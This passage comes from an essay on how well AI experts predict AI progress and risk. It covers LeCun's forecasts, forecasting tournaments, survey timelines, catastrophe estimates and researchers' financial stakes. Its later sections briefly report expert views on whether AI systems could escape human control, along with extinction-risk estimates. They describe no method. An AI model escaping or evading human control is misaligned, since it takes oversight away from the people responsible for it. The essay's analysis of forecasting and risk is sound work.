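### Mathematics

In his Harvard slides of March 2024, LeCun was describing existing language models, not making a prediction, when he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among their weaknesses. He was fairly accurate about mathematics, since the models of early 2024 often failed at school competition problems. He also listed the use of "tools", such as search engines and calculators, which was already doubtful because researchers at his own laboratory had a year earlier published Toolformer, a language model that learned to use both.

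The slide turned out to be a very poor guide to the next few years. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. According to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, but a computer has checked the proof. In November researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime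 numbers are distributed.

LeCun has adjusted to some of this. In India in 2026, he acknowledged that AI systems could win mathematical Olympiads, but he still described language models as largely advanced information retrieval outside narrow domains. Mathematics must be one of those domains, because a model can't retrieve a proof that hasn't been written yet.

### Five years for language models

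In a talk at Northeastern University on 24 May 2023, LeCun made what he called a bold prediction about language models that write one token at a time: "5 years from now, no one in their right mind will use them". This account comes from an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (bitdribble, 2023). Vapnik had used almost the same phrase about neural networks in 1995, in the bet that LeCun witnessed.

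The deadline is May 2028, so the prediction hasn't failed yet. But more than a billion people now use AI, mostly through models of this kind, and the companies that build them are still expanding. The prediction could come true only if something replaced these models almost completely within a year and a half.

LeCun's prediction would be hard to score if diffusion language models replaced models that write one token at a time. Diffusion models start with a rough version of a whole passage and refine many words at once. Google and the start-up Inception Labs both demonstrated such models in 2025. If they took over, LeCun would have been right about the mechanism that writes the answer but wrong about the need for a world model, because diffusion language models are still generative models trained on text, which he also advised researchers to abandon.

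In the same talk he predicted that language models would revolutionise software engineering, which has happened. He also expected that a few thousand paid workers could never rate enough answers to make a model a reliable source of all human knowledge, and that the job would take millions of volunteers (Northeastern Global News, *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*). He was right that paid ratings wouldn't be enough. However, programming and mathematics didn't need the volunteers, because computers could check the answers, and the volunteers never appeared for anything else. Models still give false answers in a confident tone, so this part of his criticism has held up better than the deadline.

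### Video generation

OpenAI unveiled Sora, a model that turns a written description into up to a minute of realistic video, on 15 February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). LeCun wrote in response that "modeling the world for action by generating pixels" was "as wasteful and doomed to failure" as an older idea that researchers had largely abandoned. Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry* explains that he was objecting to OpenAI's claim that Sora would lead to general simulators of the physical world. His objection was narrower than the claim critics often attribute to him, that video generation was impossible, which they say he made just before OpenAI did it.

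He also argued that realistic videos do not show that a system understands physics. In a post that VIVE reproduces, he wrote that many different videos would look plausible, and that a generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed". A robot about to push a cup has a harder problem, because it needs to predict what that particular push will do.

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed et al., 2026) supports him on this. The researchers filmed 66 physical events, such as collisions and pouring liquids, twice from each of three angles, for a total of 396 videos. They showed models the beginning of an event and compared their continuations with what actually happened. A score of 100 meant that a continuation was as close to the real video as a second recording of the same event. The best model scored less than 30. Sora's videos were the hardest to distinguish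 from real ones, but its physics score was the lowest.

Those models date from 2024, though, and scores soon rose. In April 2025, Sand AI reported a score of 56 for its video generator MAGI-1, which still makes video one piece after another. LeCun was right that realism and physical accuracy are different, but a generative model can improve at both.

A month after Sora, LeCun was less careful, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) he described a decade of attempts to learn about the world by predicting video in detail as "a complete failure essentially". He was mainly talking about whether such training gives a network a useful understanding of images, not whether it can make attractive films. In that sense, he fairly summarized his laboratory's experience, but his claim was too sweeping for the field. His prediction about "action" is still open because nobody has built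 a general-purpose robot with either kind of world model.

### Robots and household tasks

On the same podcast, Fridman asked whether millions of humanoid robots would be walking around soon. "Not soon, but it's going to happen," LeCun replied. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, so he has been right so far. This prediction was safer than his others, although the heads of some robot companies were promising much faster growth.

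He then made the stronger claim that until machines have world models, "we're not going to have significant progress in robotics". He thought robots could already find their way around a house and fetch a can from the fridge, but were far from being able to clear the table, wash up or cook. In January 2025, he said in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* that the necessary new techniques might take a few years.

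There has been considerable progress since then, much of it from the models he criticises. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. DeepMind builds its robot models on Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published the same month by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

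These results, including a controller that succeeded six times out of ten in simulation, are hard to square with what LeCun said in 2026. In April he told an audience that AI systems were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", as Brown University (2026) reported. In July he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

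These results are also a long way from housework. The factory trial was a proof of concept with a narrow set of tasks, and a simulated robot can't break anything. If a robot clearing a table of 20 objects handles each one correctly 96% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. In a factory, the robot can often pick up a dropped part and try again, but it can't do that with a wine glass. In July LeCun pointed out that there were still no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars. He is right about how much is missing, but his claim that progress would have to wait for world models has weakened.

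### Other eminent researchers

Other famous scientists have made similar mistakes, some by expecting too much and some by expecting too little:

| Who | Prediction | Deadline | Result | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernest Rutherford, 1933 | Splitting atoms won't be a source of power | None | Wrong by 1942 | What he believed in private |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Wrong | When, if ever, it will come true |
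| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Wrong, if he said it | Whether the quotation is accurate |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Missed the first deadline | How the best current systems compare on every kind of scan |

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", according to the next day's *Times*. Most physicists would have agreed. Einstein compared the attempt to shooting at birds in the dark in a country with few birds. But the *Times* report annoyed Leo Szilard, and within weeks he had thought of a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. A team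 in Chicago produced one in December 1942.

Rutherford was right that firing protons at atoms uses far more energy than it releases. His mistake was to conclude that no other method would work, and LeCun made a similar one when he treated the weaknesses of text prediction as permanent. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately warned a British official that atomic energy might one day matter for defence. If so, his public statements are a poor guide to what he believed, and the same could be true of other researchers' public predictions.

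Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made his prediction in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. It was clear and had a deadline, and it failed completely. He and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. The theorem came 29 to 59 years late, depending on what one considers important. Their General Problem Solver searched for solutions, and LeCun told Manyika he thinks they missed that in most interesting problems the number of possibilities grows too fast for a computer to search them all.

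Minsky's prediction comes from an article in *Life* magazine, which quoted him as expecting a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke "in from three to eight years". Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. A fairer test is his 1967 textbook, *Computation*, where he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". That was wrong too, but by much less. The *Life* article also reported that other researchers thought 15 years more realistic, which was still too optimistic.

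Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. In *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), Steve Lohr of *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

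Some evidence supports that. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists who used AI detected 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. But the AI was helping radiologists, who also do much besides reading scans, such as advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. Hinton's technical forecast was premature, and his career advice was plainly bad. If hospitals had followed it, they would have faced a severe shortage of radiologists by the mid-2020s.

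These four predictions don't show how often eminent scientists are right, because people still repeat them only for having failed so spectacularly. A correct remark by Rutherford about next year's experiments would not have become famous. A fair estimate would require all their predictions, including the dull ones.

### Survivorship

Assessments of LeCun's bet on neural networks are prone to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a strategy only by the people for whom it worked. Many researchers persist with unpopular ideas, and most of those ideas fail. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give machines common sense by writing down millions of facts by hand, and he worked on it until he died in 2023. He was as stubborn as LeCun and had good arguments, but Cyc never led to the general intelligence he hoped for. Journalists rarely ask for predictions from researchers like Lenat,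 whose ideas didn't succeed as they had hoped.

An invented example shows how much a single success should count. Suppose 1,000 researchers each commit their careers to an unpopular idea. A hundred of them have unusually good judgement, and their ideas succeed 20% of the time. The other 900 researchers' ideas succeed 5% of the time.

| | Researchers | One success | Two successes out of two |
|---|---|---|---|
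| Good judgement | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Ordinary judgement | 900 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Share with good judgement | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| Chance that the next unpopular idea succeeds | 6.5% | 9.6% | 15% |

After one round there are 65 winners, and 45 of them were merely lucky. Success is evidence of good judgement, since 31% of winners have it, compared with 10% of the whole group. But the chance that a winner's next unpopular idea will succeed is (0.31 × 20%) + (0.69 × 5%), or about 9.6%, which is not much higher than the 6.5% for the whole group.

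LeCun arguably has two successes, because he also backed self-supervised learning before most of his colleagues did. The second is less independent of the first than it is treated in the table, since it relied on the same neural networks and self-supervised learning succeeded with text instead of video. His next unpopular idea is that world models like JEPA will overtake language models. If the invented numbers were right, someone with his record would be more than twice as likely as the average researcher to be right about such an idea, but would still probably be wrong.

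## How well do AI experts as a group predict AI?

In recent years AI experts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve, though by less than skilled forecasters from outside the field did. There is less reason to trust their predictions about how AI will affect society, and no group has shown that it can estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The best evidence comes from surveys and forecasting tournaments, which collect all participants' forecasts in advance, so the results don't depend on which mistakes became famous.

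### When experience leads to good judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often chose the right action within seconds without comparing alternatives. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and had felt sure of judgements that turned out to be almost worthless. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, and set two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through practice and prompt feedback.

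Questions about AI differ greatly on both counts:

| Question | How regular is it? | When does the expert find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this network train properly? | Fairly regular | Within hours or weeks |
| How well will the best model do on this test next year? | Follows trends that sometimes bend | After a year |
| Which research programme will win? | Few comparable cases | After a decade or more |
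| What will AI do to jobs and politics? | Depends on laws, prices and public opinion | After years, and people will dispute the cause |
| Will AI cause human extinction? | No earlier cases | Never, or too late |

A researcher who has trained hundreds of networks can develop good intuition about the first question. LeCun's success with neural networks belongs in the third row, and it took about twenty years to become clear. Nobody can make enough bets that take that long to get much practice.

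*What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, fits this pattern. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the story's technical predictions held up, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. He could predict some of these by extending steady trends, but there was no similar trend for elections.

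### Tetlock's political experts

The largest study of expert forecasting is about politics. Starting in the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts from universities, government, business and journalism for about 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He typically asked them for the probability of each of three outcomes, such as a country's economy growing faster, more slowly or at the same rate.

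The experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, compare this baseline to a chimp throwing darts, and say that some people couldn't beat it. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends will continue, did better than the experts. But the study doesn't show that expertise is worthless. The review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* points out that students who had read only a short briefing were far less accurate than the experts, although well-informed people from other specialities did about as well as the experts.

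Style of thinking mattered more to accuracy than credentials did. Tetlock used the term "hedgehogs" for experts who explained everything with one big idea, and "foxes" for those who drew on many ideas. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them, perhaps because they knew enough to defend their theory against any evidence. Tetlock also found that the experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate.

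LeCun looks like what Tetlock called a hedgehog, someone who explains a great deal with one idea, in his case that intelligence requires a world model. This is only weak evidence against him, because Tetlock studied people predicting elections and wars, where feedback is slow and confusing. LeCun spends part of his time on experiments that can prove him wrong within days.

### Asking researchers for a date

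People have polled AI researchers for more than fifty years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes an early poll from 1972, in which Donald Michie asked people at a London lecture series when machines would match human intelligence. Most said it would take at least 50 years, which was far more sensible than the predictions of Simon and Minsky, who were much more famous.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 16 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. Many of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the study could show that the two groups made similar forecasts, but not how accurate most of those forecasts were. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Breezyscroll's *AI researchers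 suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, cites a 2012 study, apparently this one, as finding experts no more accurate than the public, which slightly overstates the result.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known surveys. It contacts everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. One question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help. According to *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, the group gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 only a year later.

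ChatGPT came out between the last two of those surveys. Researchers were right to change their minds when they saw something surprising, but a shift of 13 years in one year means the earlier date had little basis. People who used that date in 2022 to plan a career or a law would have relied on an estimate that the field soon abandoned.

Wording had an even larger effect. AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports a 50% date of 2116 for this version, 69 years later than for "every task". An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The respondents' answers were therefore inconsistent as a group, although no individual had to give inconsistent answers.

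The statistical analysis adds more uncertainty. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the survey teams fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The surveys are therefore good evidence that AI researchers consider a wide range of dates plausible, but poor evidence for any particular date.

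### How to score a probability

One outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was accurate, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

The Brier score measures calibration and knowledge together. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose four people answer the same ten questions, and seven of the ten events happen:

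| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% for every event | 0.30 |
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| 70% for every event | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven that happen, 10% for the other three | 0.01 |

The first person was right more often than not, but three confident mistakes hurt their score so much that answering "50%" every time would have been better. The third was perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which events were more likely than others. The fourth was a little too cautious but did best by far, because they could tell which events would happen.

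### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped found, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists in particular dangers, such as AI or pandemics, and superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests to forecast world events. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them.

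By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four concerned the progress of AI, three of them scores on standard tests and the fourth a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
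| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these forecasts were scored as four yes-or-no questions, the experts would get a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering "50%" each time. The comparison is a little harsh, because the test scores could have landed in many different ranges. The four results are also weaker evidence than four independent mistakes, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them.

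Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and the other group were about equally accurate. Participants were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the experts' median forecast was that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but it removed 0.01 million. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Knowing a field therefore helped with AI, where change was fast, but did not make people better forecasters in general.

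### An expert panel overtaken by events

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, as well as from 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Monthly surveys should pick up changes of mind sooner than surveys held every year or two.

Even so, AI has advanced faster than the panel expected. In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of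 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The same experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, their median date for AGI was 2050. They defined AGI as a system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every field, at no more than five times the cost.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He found that what those executives expected in six months usually took six to 18. Todd was on the expert panel and also underestimated progress. He forecast that AI would score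 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

AI has advanced in mathematics faster than most experts expected. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. Less than two years later, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) came closer, with its experts giving a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes.

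Todd's ranking needs some caution because it covers a period of exceptionally fast progress, in which anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate. Simon would have done badly in a similar test covering 1965 to 1985. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment yet. Experts could have underestimated what AI can do while being right about how slowly it changes the economy.

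The wording of the panel's results has also caused problems. The institute asked members what share of the panel would later judge that AI had progressed rapidly, slowly or in between, but at first it reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. These differ, because someone who expects a quarter of the panel to call progress "rapid" may be almost certain that the majority won't. The institute corrected the text after readers complained (discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

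### Estimates of catastrophe

Groups of experts put the risk from AI well above the asteroid-like level LeCun suggested in 2023, though the groups answered different questions. The tournament figures in the table come from the study introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the most recent figures come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

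| Who | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similar permanent loss of human power | 5%, or 10% with one wording |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 5% |
| Four leading AI models, September 2026 | The same | 12.3% |

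The 10% in the first row is another sign of how tentative people's estimates are. AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways, according to its *FAQ*. The 10% came from the version about extinction caused by people failing to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total.

Critics also doubt that survey respondents are typical. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) pointed out that only 15% of those invited took part, and that researchers who don't worry about AI may have ignored the invitation. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if none of the others agreed, that would be 6% to 8% of everyone invited. The true figure is probably much higher, because most of the groups AI Impacts compared responded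 at similar rates.

Past accuracy doesn't help decide between the experts and the superforecasters. The institute found almost no correlation between how well participants did on the 38 resolved questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The two groups also remained far apart after months of debate, even though participants had financial incentives to persuade one another.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) to look for the cause of such disagreements. Respondents fell roughly into two groups, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that might escape control. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Yet 78% agreed that technical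 researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

People who know more about AI safety may worry more because those who were already worried had more reason to read about it. Specialists in any danger, from asteroids to fraud, have usually chosen the subject because they think it matters. Knowing the arguments also doesn't always make people worry. LeCun has known the argument about instrumental goals since at least 2019, when he debated it with Russell, and he rejects it.

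A survey can also measure what researchers want, which is different from what they expect. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% might agree with them, if they think 1% is far too high.

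### What a group adds to one famous voice

The average of several forecasts scores better than the forecasters do on average. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. The average forecast, 40%, scores 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, the average forecast scores 0.16, while the two forecasters average 0.20. This holds whenever the forecasts differ, because squaring makes large errors count disproportionately. The better of the two forecasters can still beat the average, but that only helps someone who knows in advance which one it will be.

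In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. A reader who follows only LeCun, or only Hinton, loses that improvement and needs some other reason to think they have picked the right person.

A larger group helps much less when its members make the same mistakes. If each of n forecasters typically misses by σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

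σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 experts each tend to misjudge a date by 10 years and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is off by about 1 year. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by 7.1 years, and asking 10,000 experts would reduce that only to 7.07.

AI experts may make the same mistakes because they read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often trained under the same few people. In 2022 both tournament groups gave too low a probability to all four AI results, so no average of their forecasts could have been good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the best models about level with superforecasters in July 2026. Adding those models to the group may not help much, though, because they learned from much of the same text, including what experts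 had written about AI.

An average can also hide disagreement between experts, which can be the most useful information. If half of a panel puts a risk at 0.1% and the other half at 20%, the mean is about 10%, an estimate nobody on the panel gave. On the institute's expert panel, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts.

The International AI Safety Report describes where experts agree and disagree, rather than taking a vote or averaging their views. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute, including an advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments and several international bodies. The first full edition, published in January 2025, recorded broad agreement that existing systems were not capable of escaping human control. On future systems, it reported that some experts considered this outcome implausible, some thought it likely,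 and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report therefore presented its chair's own alarm as one of several respectable positions.

The disadvantage is that the process is slow. The writers finished their text in early December 2024, and before it appeared OpenAI announced that its model o3 had done much better than earlier models on difficult tests of reasoning and programming. Bengio had to add a note about this at the front. In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter updates between editions.

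## Do money, age or distance from current work distort what senior researchers say?

LeCun now chairs a company that will be worth much less if he is wrong about language models. That gives him a reason to keep his opinion, but it can't be why he formed it, because he was already calling language models a dead end while his employer at the time was building them. Age explains almost nothing about the split between the three laureates. Distance from current work matters more, since none of the three builds the strongest models. The people who build those models, however, have large financial stakes in them.

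### What each of them stands to gain

Within about a month of announcing that he would leave Meta, LeCun was in talks to raise money for AMI Labs at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion, as Smith (2025) reported. In March 2026 the company, not yet three months old, announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at that valuation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Including the new money, AMI was worth about $4.5 billion on paper. It is building world models on the premise that language models will never understand the physical world. The investors include Nvidia, but Nvidia also sells chips to language-model companies, so its investment is weak evidence for that premise.

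LeCun has other business interests too. He chairs the technical research board of Logical Intelligence, a start-up that develops energy-based reasoning systems. In August 2026 he became a partner in 224 Ventures, a fund with more than $100 million in assets that invests in young AI companies. Its three partners split any profits equally. The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* adds that he had invested in Perplexity, whose search engine relies on language models, and in Groq, whose chips run them. He can therefore also make money from the technology he criticises, though probably much less than he could from AMI.

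Outsiders can't see all of these connections. In July 2026 another fund, Extelligence Invest, named LeCun as a partner and collapsed within about eight hours because of undisclosed "exclusive relationships" with other funds, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s new VC fund lasted eight hours. Then it vanished*. LeCun called the episode a miscommunication.

The people who warn of danger have interests as well:

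| Person | Main stakes | Views that would suit them |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | AMI Labs and 224 Ventures; Meta until 2025 | Language models are a dead end, and AI needs few restrictions |
| Hinton | Early investment in Cohere, a language-model company; Google until 2023 | AI is valuable and safe enough to sell |
| Bengio | University post; LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop safer AI | AI is dangerous, and a safer design is possible |
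| Dario Amodei and Sam Altman | They run Anthropic and OpenAI | Their models are powerful, and they can be trusted with them |

Bengio has a stake even though his organization, LawZero, is a nonprofit. It started with about $30 million from donors, several of whom give money because they worry about AI and would have less reason to fund him if he stopped worrying. Hinton's known investments would give him a reason to play down the danger, but his warnings have brought him a large audience, which some people value more than money.

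### Statements against interest

American courts usually refuse to hear second-hand reports of what someone said. One exception applies when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to their own money or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The same reasoning is useful outside court, because people rarely invent claims that hurt them. But it only helps to judge whether someone is sincere, not whether they are right.

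LeCun criticised language models while he worked at Meta, which had staked its AI strategy on them, and this is good evidence that he meant what he said. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025). He kept criticising language models, and later told the *Financial Times* that many people at Meta would have preferred him not to.

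The claim went against Meta's interest much more clearly than against LeCun's own. He had a Turing Award and a chair at New York University, so he could annoy his employer without much risk to his career. The claim also helped his research programme, which was an alternative to language models.

LeCun's view that AI doesn't threaten humanity has never been tested in the same way, because it suited Meta and now suits AMI Labs. Meta gave away its Llama models, and strict safety rules could have stopped it from doing so. That doesn't make his view insincere, but his independence on language models doesn't show that he has been equally independent on risk.

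Since LeCun founded AMI, the dead-end claim has also been an argument for investing in his company. Dina reported him repeating it in July 2026, but that added nothing to the evidence of his sincerity from the Meta years. The bigger concern is whether he could still change his mind. A professor who abandons a research programme suffers some embarrassment, but LeCun would also have to explain himself to investors who put in a billion dollars. He has conceded that language models excel at programming and mathematics, which does AMI little harm because it is aiming at the physical world. Conceding that they could control robots well would harm him much more, and would be much stronger evidence that he changes his views in response to results.

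Hinton, the best-known example on the other side, said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He was 75 and had said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he gave up less than someone in mid-career would have. Leaving removed a conflict of interest and is some evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't help us judge whether the chance of extinction is 10%, 20% or close to zero.

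Jacob Coxon gave up more when he left Anthropic in September 2026, aged 27, two months before his shares in the company would have vested. In a post that drew wide attention, he wrote that people at the leading AI companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Ben Goertzel replied that Coxon had held such views before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic. If that is right, Coxon's sacrifice still shows that he was sincere, but he would not be an example of someone who became alarmed because of what he saw inside the companies, which would be more informative for outsiders.

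Even an outspoken scientist may say less about his employer while he works there, so an employee's silence shouldn't count as agreement. As he was leaving Meta, LeCun admitted that the published test results for its Llama 4 model "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different versions of the model for different tests, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The Decoder points out that this had come out almost immediately after the release in April 2025. LeCun confirmed it only on his way out, and doing so embarrassed a team he didn't belong to.

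### Do safety researchers have an agenda?

LeCun makes the same kind of accusation against his opponents. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in it consider AI a leading threat. LeCun called the movement "super toxic" and said its followers at AI companies suffer from "paranoia".

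He also pointed to a family connection. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *‘I think he's completely deluded’*. Several of Anthropic's founders have attended effective altruism events, so the connection is real, but it could mean either that the movement made people worry or that they joined it because they were already worried.

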